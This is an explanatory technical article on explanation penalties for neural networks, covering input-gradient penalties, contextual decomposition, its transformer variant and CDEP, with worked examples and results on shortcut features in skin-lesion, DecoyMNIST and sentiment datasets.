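# Explanation penalties built on contextual decomposition, relevance propagation and influence functions

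## What an explanation penalty is and how it enters training

An explanation penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that grows when the network bases its predictions on parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. Ordinary training corrects only wrong answers. The penalty adds a check on how the network reached its answers, using an explanation method, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. Researchers use such penalties when the training data contain a misleading pattern that they know about but cannot easily remove.

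A well-known example comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which publishes pictures of skin lesions with their diagnoses. In a popular version of the collection, about half of the benign lesions have a colored patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, found that a network trained on these pictures in the usual way treats the patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. This doesn't lower the network's test score on other pictures from the same collection, but it could cause the network to miss a melanoma in a patient with a band-aid.

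The patch is a shortcut feature, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Longer training on the same pictures does not fix this, because the labels give the network little reason to prefer the lesion to the patch. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trace this to underspecification, in which many settings of a network's parameters reach the same training loss while relying on different features. More varied data would help, but Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, note that collecting it may be impractical in fields such as healthcare. An explanation penalty instead supplies information about which features the network should rely on.

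### The penalized loss

Rieger and colleagues write the training problem in a general form that leaves the explanation method open:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\, \text{expl}_X\big)$$

$X$ stands for the inputs, $y$ for their labels and $f_\theta$ for the network with parameters $\theta$. The first term is the prediction error, usually the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. In the second term, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ is the explanation computed from the current network, $\text{expl}_X$ is the explanation the person wants, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ measures how far apart they are. $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation error counts relative to the prediction error. For the skin images, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ is the importance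 score of the patch and $\text{expl}_X$ is zero.

The person's knowledge usually enters as a mask, an array the same shape as the input, with a 1 at each feature the network should not use and a 0 everywhere else. Each training example has its own mask, so the patch can be in a different place in every image. An example whose mask is all zeros adds nothing to the explanation error, so the dataset can be partly annotated. Drawing masks by hand is slow, but a program can draw them if the shortcut is regular enough. Rieger and colleagues, for example, located the patches by their color.

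Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that people can more easily name a bad reason for a prediction than the full set of good ones. Marking what is wrong is therefore easier for annotators than marking what is right. However, a network penalized for using one shortcut may switch to another that nobody has masked. The penalty also depends on accurate masks, because a wrong mask teaches the network something wrong, just as a wrong label does.

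### Penalizing the input gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient as the explanation. For each input feature, the input gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Their loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

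for $N$ examples with $D$ features each and $K$ classes. $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ on example $n$, and $A_{nd}$ is the mask. The middle term is the explanation penalty, and the last is the usual restraint on large weights. With the mask set to zero everywhere, ordinary training remains. With it set to one everywhere, the loss discourages sensitivity to any input at all.

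Later papers call this penalty RRR, after the original paper's title, or Grad-Reg, for gradient regularization. Friedrich and colleagues and some others in this literature use "IG" for input gradients, but it normally stands for integrated gradients, a different method that averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients at irrelevant features and leave the relevant ones alone, since nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. They differentiated log-probabilities because that worked best in practice. $\lambda_1$ is hard to set because the validation images normally contain the same shortcut as the training images, so validation accuracy can favor a network that exploits it. They advise raising $\lambda_1$ until the prediction error and the penalty are about the same size, which in most of their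 experiments meant 1,000. A factor of ten either way made little difference, but with far too large a value the network did no better than guessing. This is unsurprising, because a network that gives all $K$ classes equal probability has zero penalty, whatever it does with the masked features. The derivative of $\sum_k \log \hat{y}_k$ with respect to the network's raw score for class $j$ is $1 - K\hat{y}_j$, which is zero for every class when all the probabilities equal $1/K$.

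A single unit shows the mechanism. Let $h = \text{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. At $x = (2, 1)$ the output is 1 and the input gradient is $(1, -1)$, so raising $x_1$ a little raises the output by the same amount, and raising $x_2$ lowers it. If the mask marks $x_2$ and the penalty is applied directly to $h$, its value is $(-1)^2 = 1$. While the unit is active, its gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $w_2$, so the penalty is $w_2^2$ and its derivative with respect to $w_2$ is $2w_2 = -2$. A step of gradient descent therefore moves $w_2$ from $-1$ toward 0, which weakens the unit's dependence on $x_2$.

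That calculation took one derivative with respect to the input, to get the penalty, and another with respect to the weight, to reduce it. Computing this gradient of a gradient in a deep network is called double backpropagation, and Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun used it in 1992 to improve generalization. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes it as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, made up of the forward pass followed by the backward pass that yields the input gradient. Software does this by recording the first backward pass and differentiating through the record, without building the full matrix of second derivatives. The method also works for ReLU networks. The input gradients of their raw class scores are constant over whole regions of input space, but they still vary with the weights, as $w_2$ did above, and training adjusts the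 weights.

### The standard test and how to score it

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on DecoyMNIST, a dataset that most later work has reused. It adds a gray square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square is $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a zero has a white square and a nine has a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade is random. A network that relies on the square will therefore do well in training but badly in the test.

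Their small network, with two hidden layers, reached 96% test accuracy on plain MNIST. When trained on the decoy version without a penalty, it scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the squares masked and penalized, test accuracy returned to the level of plain MNIST. The unpenalized score depends heavily on the network and the training set-up. Rieger and colleagues report 60.1%, and Friedrich and colleagues report 78.9%. A penalty's gain is therefore meaningful only relative to the unpenalized score from the same paper. Friedrich and colleagues also use a harder fashion version, which has the same squares on images of clothing.

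DecoyMNIST is easy in one respect, because the square never overlaps the digit and always sits in a corner. Heo and colleagues also use the name Decoy-MNIST, but for a much harder dataset in which the decoy fills half of the image and randomly swaps places with the digit. Their unpenalized network reached only 15.1% accuracy. Because the datasets differ, their results do not belong in a table with the others.

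Plain accuracy serves well enough for ten digits in roughly equal numbers. It misleads on the skin images, where 19,372 of the 21,654 lesions with a certain diagnosis are benign and a program that always answers "benign" would be right 89% of the time. Papers on such data report other measures:

- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
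- **F1** combines precision $P$, the share of images called malignant that really are, with recall $R$, the share of malignant images that the network catches, as $2PR/(P+R)$. The program that always answers "benign" catches none and scores 0.
- **Worst-group accuracy** is the accuracy on whichever group of test images the network handles worst. The groups usually come from crossing the label with the presence of the shortcut, for example benign lesions without a patch.

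AUC and F1 can both be misleadingly high when the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images. Worst-group accuracy is less easily inflated. Fel and colleagues trained a large image model to tell landbirds from waterbirds on pictures in which the background always matched the bird, then tested it on every combination of bird and background. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination was 51.6%, close to chance. Adding a penalty of the same general form, applied to a direction inside the network that represents the background, raised it to between 93% and 97.7%.

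### Three complaints about the input gradient

The input gradient is simple to compute and worked on DecoyMNIST, but researchers began looking for replacements because they objected to what it measures and the computing resources it requires.

A gradient penalty acts on single inputs. In the unit above, setting $x_2$ to 0 and keeping $x_1 = 2$ gives an output of 2, while setting $x_1$ to 0 and keeping $x_2 = 1$ gives 0. Together the two inputs give 1, one less than the sum of their separate effects. This difference is a feature interaction, the part of a group's score that its members' separate scores do not account for, and the gradient $(1, -1)$ has no entry for it. Rieger and colleagues therefore object that a gradient penalty can discourage reliance on particular pixels but is poorly suited to features that consist of many pixels acting together. Ross and colleagues had already conceded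 that masks are hard to specify when individual inputs mean little to a person, as pixels often do.

The gradient is also local. At $x = (1, 2)$, the same unit's output and gradient are both zero, so a penalty on the gradient for $x_2$ is zero too, although lowering $x_2$ to 0 would switch the unit on. Heo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small network with two inputs, one of them irrelevant. After training with the gradient penalty, the decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant input at any training point but still bent with it elsewhere. Only a strong general restraint on the weights straightened the boundary, and such smoothing can reduce accuracy. They also proved a similar result for Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. Even when the derivative is forced to zero at the training points, predictions can still change with the irrelevant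 feature unless the fitted functions are already very smooth. Their criticism extends to other penalties on example-by-example explanations, so a new explanation method does not automatically avoid the problem.

A gradient penalty also increases the computation and memory needed for training. Etmann counts the layer-sized linear operations in one training step of a network with $L$ layers, and finds $2L - 1$ in ordinary training and $5L - 2$ with a general gradient penalty. For 16 layers, that is 31 compared with 78. Memory use rises because the computer must hold the intermediate results of both passes, and Rieger and colleagues say it more than doubles. They also object that the method needs every component of the network to be twice differentiable, but this matters less in practice because networks built from ReLUs still train under the penalty.

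For linear models, Fel and colleagues proved that penalties on several common explanations, including the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and the change in output when a feature is deleted, all lead to the same solutions, provided that some solution fits the task equally well without the unwanted feature. In a deep network, these penalties lead to different solutions, and the alternatives to RRR use quite different scores. Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) penalizes a score that a modified forward pass computes for a whole group of features. ISNet penalizes the share of the output that a backward pass assigns to an image's background. "Right for better reasons" (RBR) multiplies the input gradient by an estimate of how altering a training example would change the model.

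## How contextual decomposition scores a group of features

Contextual decomposition (CD) divides each output of a trained network into a part that comes from a chosen group of input features and a part that involves anything else. The group can be a single pixel, all the pixels of a colored patch, or a phrase in a sentence. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced the method for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one word at a time. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2019) extended it to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. The convolutional rules are simpler, so they come first.

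Call the group $S$. CD starts by making two copies of the input. In the first, $\beta$, every feature outside $S$ is set to zero, and in the second, $\gamma$, every feature inside $S$ is. The two copies add up to the input. At each layer, a rule turns the incoming pair into an outgoing pair that adds up to the layer's true activation:

$$\beta_i + \gamma_i = g_i(x)$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the activation of layer $i$. At the last layer, $\beta$ contains the group's score for each class, on the scale of the network's raw class scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) say in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* that one such calculation takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

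$\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up exactly to the output of every layer, but many other ways of dividing that output would too. When a unit's output depends on $\beta$ and $\gamma$ jointly, the rules assign a share of it to the group by convention.

### The rules for convolutional networks

A linear or convolutional layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds a bias $b$. The multiplication is easy to divide, because $W(\beta + \gamma) = W\beta + W\gamma$. Call the two products $u_\beta = W\beta_{i-1}$ and $u_\gamma = W\gamma_{i-1}$. The bias comes from no input at all, and CD shares it out in proportion to their absolute sizes:

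$$\beta_i = u_\beta + \frac{|u_\beta|}{|u_\beta| + |u_\gamma|}\, b, \qquad \gamma_i = u_\gamma + \frac{|u_\gamma|}{|u_\beta| + |u_\gamma|}\, b$$

Contextual decomposition divides the bias separately for each unit. If $W\beta$ is three times as large as $W\gamma$ at some unit, the group receives three quarters of that unit's bias.

For a ReLU, the group gets credit for what the unit would output if $\beta$ were its entire input, and $\gamma$ takes the remainder:

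$$\beta_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

Any effect that depends on both the group and the remaining features therefore ends up in $\gamma$, so $\gamma$ generally differs from the score the remaining features would get as their own group.

Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window of an image. CD finds the position where the true activation $\beta + \gamma$ is largest and passes on the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from that position. It discards the group's $\beta$ at every other position in the window, even if it is larger.

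### A feature interaction, worked through

The unit from the previous section, $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, outputs 1 at $x = (2, 1)$. It has no bias, so only the weights and the ReLU matter.

| Group $S$ | $\beta$ before ReLU | $\gamma$ before ReLU | $\beta$ after ReLU | $\gamma$ after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1\}$ | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| $\{x_2\}$ | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

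The CD interaction between two groups $A$ and $B$ is the score of the combined group minus the two separate scores:

$$I(A, B) = \beta(A \cup B) - \beta(A) - \beta(B)$$

For this unit it is $1 - 2 - 0 = -1$, which matches the earlier result from setting one input at a time to 0. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses the same subtraction to measure how pairs of features inside a network combine at a ReLU. Crosscoders represent a network's internal activations as sums of learned features.

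The table also shows that $x_2$ scores 0 by itself, even though raising it lowers the output, because the ReLU cuts off its negative $\beta$. A penalty on the score of $\{x_2\}$ alone would be zero here, whereas the input-gradient penalty on the same feature was 1. The interaction does reflect the effect, even at $x = (1, 2)$, where the gradient vanishes. The scores there are 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 0 for both together, so the interaction is again $-1$.

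### The original rule for LSTMs

An LSTM carries a memory, the cell state $c_t$, from one word to the next, together with a hidden state $h_t$ that finally goes to the classifier. At word $t$ it computes

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate new content. The forget gate $f_t$, input gate $i_t$ and output gate $o_t$ contain values between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory stays, how much new content enters and how much of the memory reaches $h_t$. Each gate is a sigmoid of three contributions added together, from the current word, the previous hidden state and a bias. The content $g_t$ is a tanh of a similar sum.

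CD first divides each sigmoid or tanh into one term per contribution. With two contributions $y_1$ and $y_2$, the term for $y_1$ is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

This averages the effects of adding $y_1$ first and adding it second. With more contributions, the average runs over all possible orders, as in the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing a joint payoff among players.

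CD then multiplies out the products in the equation for $c_t$. Products of two phrase terms, or of a phrase term and a bias, go to $\beta$. Products that involve a word outside the phrase go to $\gamma$, as does the product of two biases. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, count 15 products, of which 5 go to $\beta$. To get $h_t$, CD splits $\tanh(c_t)$ in two using the same averaging and multiplies both parts by the whole output gate, because Murdoch and his co-authors found no benefit in splitting that gate too.

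The products let the method detect negation. Suppose an LSTM has read "not good", and "not" has changed the gate through which the content of "good" passes. The product of that gate term and that content goes to $\gamma$ when the group is "good" alone and to $\beta$ when the group is "not good", and this difference appears in the interaction between the two words.

Applied to the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(2, 1)$, the averaging itself gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5, $x_2$ a score of $-0.5$ and the pair a score of 1. The suppressing input $x_2$ now gets a negative score of its own, and the interaction is 0 instead of the $-1$ given by the ReLU rule. If a unit outputs zero for zero input, the averaged terms add up to its output, so two groups that together make up its whole input cannot interact there.

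Jumelet and colleagues also questioned the choice of products. They studied how a language model picks the verb in sentences such as "The boys near the car greet", where the verb must agree with "boys". The words in between affect when the network uses the subject's grammatical number, so discarding every product that involves them loses relevant information. Their generalized version credits the phrase with its content that passes through a gate controlled by words outside the phrase. Using this version, they found that plural verbs depended strongly on the subject but singular verbs did not, and concluded that the network treats the singular as a default.

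### What the bias does to the score

The unit $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is a clear example of interaction between inputs. At $x = (1, 1)$ it outputs 1, but the output drops to 0 if either input is set to 0.

The rules for convolutional networks give $x_1$ and $x_2$ an interaction of zero. When $S = \{x_1\}$, both $W\beta$ and $W\gamma$ are 1, so each side gets half of the bias of $-1$, which leaves $\beta = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The ReLU does not change this. By symmetry, $x_2$ also scores 0.5. When $S$ contains both inputs, the group gets the whole bias and scores $2 - 1 = 1$. Subtracting the two individual scores from the group's score gives an interaction of $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$.

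The next table compares this with other ways of handling the bias. The two averaging rows extend the LSTM rule to a ReLU. In one, the bias always comes first in the order of addition, which Murdoch and colleagues found works better. In the other, it can come anywhere in the order, as Jumelet and colleagues recommend.

| Convention | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias shared in proportion (convolutional rule) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
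| Whole bias assigned to $\gamma$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average over orders, bias first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all orders | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/2 | −1/6 |
| Inputs outside the group set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row matches the plain description of the unit. It corresponds to the method in *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020), which scores a group by the change in output when its features replace those of a neutral baseline input. That method also depends on a convention, the choice of baseline, and it runs the network on inputs that may be unlike anything in the training data. In practice, a CD interaction score of zero does not establish that a network uses two features independently.

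Jumelet and colleagues first ran their experiments with the bias fixed in first position, and discovered only after peer review how much this inflated the bias's contribution. The correction changed their numbers but not their conclusions.

Sharing the bias in proportion also makes a feature's score depend on the values of other features. If $x_1$ stays at 1, its score is 0 when $x_2 = 0$, 0.5 when $x_2 = 1$ and 0.75 when $x_2 = 3$. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) regard this as a flaw in both versions of CD. They argue that measuring what two phrases add by being combined requires a score for each phrase that does not depend on the other.

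Rewriting a network can also change its scores, even if the network still computes the same function. Suppose a linear first layer computes $x_1 - 1$ and $x_2$, and a ReLU unit adds the results. The output is the same as before for every input, but only $x_1$ feeds the unit with the bias, so $x_1$ receives the whole bias. At $(1, 1)$, the scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, also trace this failure to the division of the bias.

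They nevertheless hold that CD preserves symmetry, meaning that it treats two features alike if swapping them never changes the output. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), a survey, lists CD as failing this requirement. The rewritten unit is a counterexample to symmetry because its two inputs are interchangeable and have equal values but receive different scores. Their interactions with another feature can also differ. If the ReLU unit also adds a third input with the value $-0.5$, that input has an interaction of 0 with $x_1$ and $-0.5$ with $x_2$.

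### Tests on sentiment and simulated data

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. One set of reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, also has human ratings for the phrases within each sentence. They searched it for negations, which they identified as phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with an expression such as "not" or "lacks". To calculate the interaction in each phrase, they subtracted the CD scores of the negation word and the words it negates from the score of the whole phrase. These interactions clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". The only other method in the comparison that could produce such scores was leave-one-out, which deletes words and records the change in output. Its scores for the two kinds of phrase overlapped around zero.

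Another test used reviews in which a third to two thirds of the text has the opposite sentiment to the whole. It measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each method's scores separated positive passages from negative ones. CD scored 0.74, compared with 0.61 for the gradient, 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.33 for integrated gradients. CD's advantage was smaller for single words. On the treebank, its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients. On Yelp reviews, CD's correlation was 0.52, slightly below the 0.56 of an earlier decomposition method.

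These tests compare CD with human judgments or with a second classifier. The LSTM classified 87.2% of the treebank reviews correctly, so it had probably learned something about negation, but human labels cannot confirm how it reached a particular answer.

Janizek and colleagues avoided this problem with simulated data. They generated labels by adding up 20 interactions between pairs of ten random features, and trained a network whose predictions correlated with the labels at over 0.99. They then removed the interactions that each explanation method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error grew. The error grew more slowly with the convolutional version of CD than with their own method, Integrated Hessians, so CD was worse at finding the strongest interactions.

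Jin and colleagues compared scores from both versions of CD with human ratings of phrases from the treebank. On an LSTM, scores from the original rules correlated with the ratings at 0.47, and scores from the later rules at 0.19. On BERT, a transformer language model, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.37. Feeding the phrase alone to the network gave higher correlations than either version, 0.56 on the LSTM and 0.49 on BERT.

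They improved CD by averaging each activation's division over many surrounding texts sampled from a language model, which raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.60. Their results suggest that the rules need to be tested again before they are used on a different kind of network, but provide little evidence about how the later rules perform on the image networks that Singh, Murdoch and Yu designed them for.

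### Building groups automatically

Someone must choose the group before CD can score it. If the shortcut feature is known, the mask specifies the group. In an unfamiliar network, trying every group is impossible, and even scoring all pairs of $d$ features takes on the order of $d^2$ forward passes.

Singh, Murdoch and Yu developed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds groups from the bottom up. It scores every feature separately and selects those whose scores are close to the highest. It then tries adding a neighboring word or pixel to each selected group and ranks the enlarged groups by their CD interaction. Repeating this produces a tree of nested groups, each with a score. For the phrase "not very good", ACD first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive group, then adds "not", which makes the score negative.

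In a test of whether such trees help people, 11 participants saw explanations of two networks and had to pick the more accurate one. The worse network had some of its weights randomized. Participants saw some examples that only the better network classified correctly and others that only the worse one did, so they could not just choose the network that gave the right answers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, participants did better than chance only with ACD. On movie reviews, they did better than chance with both plain CD and ACD, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The test is modest evidence because it had so few participants.

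Singh and colleagues also describe an extension called TRIM (transformation importance), for cases where individual pixels mean little. TRIM applies an invertible transformation to the input, such as a Fourier transform, and places the inverse in front of the network. CD can then score a group of frequencies just as it scores a group of pixels.

### Contextual decomposition for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need an additional rule for attention. In an attention head, each position in a text computes a query, and every position it can read from supplies a key and a value. The match between query and key determines a weight, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, first divide the queries $q$, keys $k$ and values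 $v$ with the linear rule. They then compute the group's part of the match $m$, of the weights $a$ and of the output $z$ from $\beta$ terms alone:

$$\beta_m = \frac{\beta_k^{\top}\beta_q}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \beta_a = \text{softmax}(\beta_m), \qquad \beta_z = \beta_a\, \beta_v$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. In each case, $\gamma$ is the true quantity minus $\beta$.

The softmax step can give a word a different attention weight from the one the network gave it. Suppose the group is a single word, and a different position attends to it in the first layer. That position's query has no $\beta$ part, so $\beta_m$ is a row of zeros, and its softmax is a row of equal weights. In a text of ten words, the word's value enters $\beta_z$ with a weight of 0.1, even if the network gave it a weight of 0.9, and the rest goes to $\gamma$. Jin and colleagues, who had already applied their version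 of CD to BERT, chose not to decompose the softmax.

Hsu and colleagues used the method, which they call CD-T, to find circuits rather than to score inputs. Circuits are small sets of attention heads that carry out a particular task. For each head, $\beta$ starts as the head's output on the current text minus its average output, and $\gamma$ starts as that average. The rules carry both forward to later heads or to the final output, and the circuit includes heads with a large ratio of $\beta$ to $\gamma$.

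On three standard tasks, the scores separated heads in circuits that researchers had found by hand from all other heads, with an average AUC of 97%. The search took seconds, while an established method that alters activations one by one often took hours. However, the hand-found circuits reproduced the models' behavior better than CD-T circuits of the same size. The ratio also ignores sign, so heads that work against the task can rank as high as heads that help.

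In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) adapted CD-T to ordinary text, where it is hard to construct the carefully matched examples that Hsu and colleagues average over. They instead averaged each head's output over equal numbers of examples from every class, and scored heads by how far their $\beta$ pushes toward the correct label. In an Indonesian sentiment task, they selected about 63 of the 512 heads in a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Replacing those heads' outputs with their averages cut accuracy by 53%, compared with 14% for an equal number of other heads chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the selected heads for related languages. Their method uses CD to decide which weights to train, whereas CDEP puts the CD score into the loss.

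## Penalizing contextual decomposition scores, including those of interacting features

CDEP adds CD scores to the training loss, so that training changes the network's weights until each marked group of features has the score that a person has chosen for it. Rieger and colleagues write the loss as

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i\sum_c -y_{i,c}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - \text{expl}_{x_{i,S}} \big\rVert_1$$

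The first term is the usual cross-entropy, summed over training examples $i$ and classes $c$. In the second term, $S$ runs over the feature groups the person marked in example $i$. The group's CD score is $\beta(x_{i,S})$, with one entry per class, and its target is $\text{expl}_{x_{i,S}}$. The double bars stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences.

Friedrich and colleagues note that CDEP takes groups of features, whereas other penalties take a mask. A mask can define one such group, but an example can have several groups, each with its own target, which need not be zero.

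The unit from the earlier sections, $h = \text{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ with weights 1 and $-1$, shows how CDEP differs from a gradient penalty. At $x = (2, 1)$, the CD score of $x_1$ is $\text{ReLU}(w_1x_1) = 2$. With a target of zero, the L1 distance is also 2, and its derivative with respect to $w_1$ stays at $x_1 = 2$ until $w_1$ reaches zero. The derivative of the squared gradient penalty is $2w_1$, which shrinks with the weight, so CDEP reduces small remaining effects more strongly. CDEP also does not change some weights that a gradient penalty would. Here $x_2$ has a CD score of zero, so penalizing that score leaves $w_2$ at $-1$. Any feature whose input value is zero also has a CD score of zero, whatever its weight.

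Rieger and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10,000 and kept each one fixed during training. They suggest that setting $\lambda$ in proportion to the prediction error could make training more stable. Ross and colleagues similarly advise keeping the two loss terms about equal.

### What a target of zero means after the softmax

The formula omits the softmax that Rieger and colleagues apply to the CD scores before comparing them with the targets. A softmax never returns exactly zero, so the meaning of "zero importance" depends on which numbers it normalizes together.

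If these were the group's scores for the different classes, a target of zero would do nothing. The resulting probabilities always add up to 1, so their L1 distance from zero would be 1 for every possible network. But Rieger and colleagues apply the softmax to the output of CD, which they define as the pair $(\beta, \gamma)$. Read this way, it compares the group's score for each class with the remainder of that class's raw score:

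$$s = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{\gamma}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma - \beta}}$$

A target of zero now requires $\beta$ to be far below $\gamma$, which is not the same as $\beta = 0$:

| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Distance of $\beta$ from zero | Softmax score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| −2 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |

A group that contributes nothing to a class can therefore receive almost any penalty, depending on $\gamma$. A group that lowers the class's score by 2 receives hardly any penalty when $\gamma$ is 1, although it influences the prediction.

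The softmax also makes it possible to reduce the penalty without changing any prediction. Suppose that, in the last layer, the group contributes 1 to a class and everything else contributes 3, with no bias. The softmax score is then 0.12. Adding a bias of 4 to every class doesn't change the predicted probabilities, which depend only on differences between classes. CD gives a quarter of the new bias to the group, so the group's CD score $\beta$ doubles to 2 and $\gamma$ rises to 6. The softmax score then falls to 0.02, which reduces the penalty.

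Another weakness is that the softmax flattens at both ends. Its slope with respect to $\beta$ is $s(1 - s)$, which is 0.25 when $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal but only about 0.002 when $\beta$ is larger by 6. The penalty's gradient is therefore small for a group that already dominates a class's score. Penalizing the distance of $\beta$ from zero would avoid all of these problems. Rieger and colleagues judged their networks mainly by test accuracy, which can improve whether or not $\beta$ ends up near zero.

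### Setting a whole group to zero

The most direct use of CDEP is to mark the whole shortcut feature as one group and set the target for its contextual decomposition score to zero. This suits a shortcut that occupies its own pixels or words, like the colored patches beside skin lesions.

The gray squares in DecoyMNIST are another example. Averaged over thirty runs, test accuracy was 60.1% without a penalty, 97.2% with CDEP, 99.0% with the input-gradient penalty and 97.8% with a penalty on expected gradients, which average input gradients along paths from many reference images to the actual one. Rieger and colleagues regard the three penalties as roughly equal here. The square never overlaps the digit, so penalizing its pixels one at a time works as well as penalizing them together, and the test gives no reason to prefer a score for groups.

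For text, Rieger and colleagues planted misleading words in the training reviews of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and trained an LSTM to classify the reviews as positive or negative. They made three versions of the data:

- In the first, every positive review contains the word "text" at a random position, and every negative review contains "video". Neither word occurs in the original reviews.
- In the second, "a" appears only in positive reviews and "the" only in negative ones. This affects the 27% of reviews that use these articles.
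- In the third, "she" appears only in positive reviews and "he" only in negative ones, which affects about 2% of the reviews.

CDEP gave the planted words a target of zero. The test reviews did not have the planted pattern.

| Planted words | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" / "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "a" / "the" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" / "he" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

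The pronoun figures cover only test reviews that contain a pronoun, and accuracy on the other reviews did not change. All three gains are several times larger than the variation between runs. Only one review in fifty contained the pronoun shortcut, but that was enough to mislead the network and enough for the penalty to work.

The table has no row for an LSTM trained on the original reviews, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy CDEP restored. The LSTM that Murdoch and colleagues trained on this collection reached 87.2%, but it was a different network. The experiment shows that CDEP reduces reliance on single words, but because Rieger and colleagues did not try the other penalties on text, it does not show that a gradient penalty would have done worse.

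### Setting single pixels to zero

In ColorMNIST, Rieger and colleagues gave each digit a distinct color in the training images and inverted the colors in the test images. A mask can't remove this shortcut alone, because covering a digit's color also covers its shape. Without a penalty, the network scored 0.2% on the test images, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the colors now indicated the wrong digits.

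They reasoned that a single pixel can reveal a color, but only a group of pixels can reveal a shape. They therefore treated each pixel as its own group and set its target score to zero, but did not penalize the scores of larger groups. Scoring every pixel in every image would have taken too long, so they sampled pixels for each batch, favoring positions where digits often appear.

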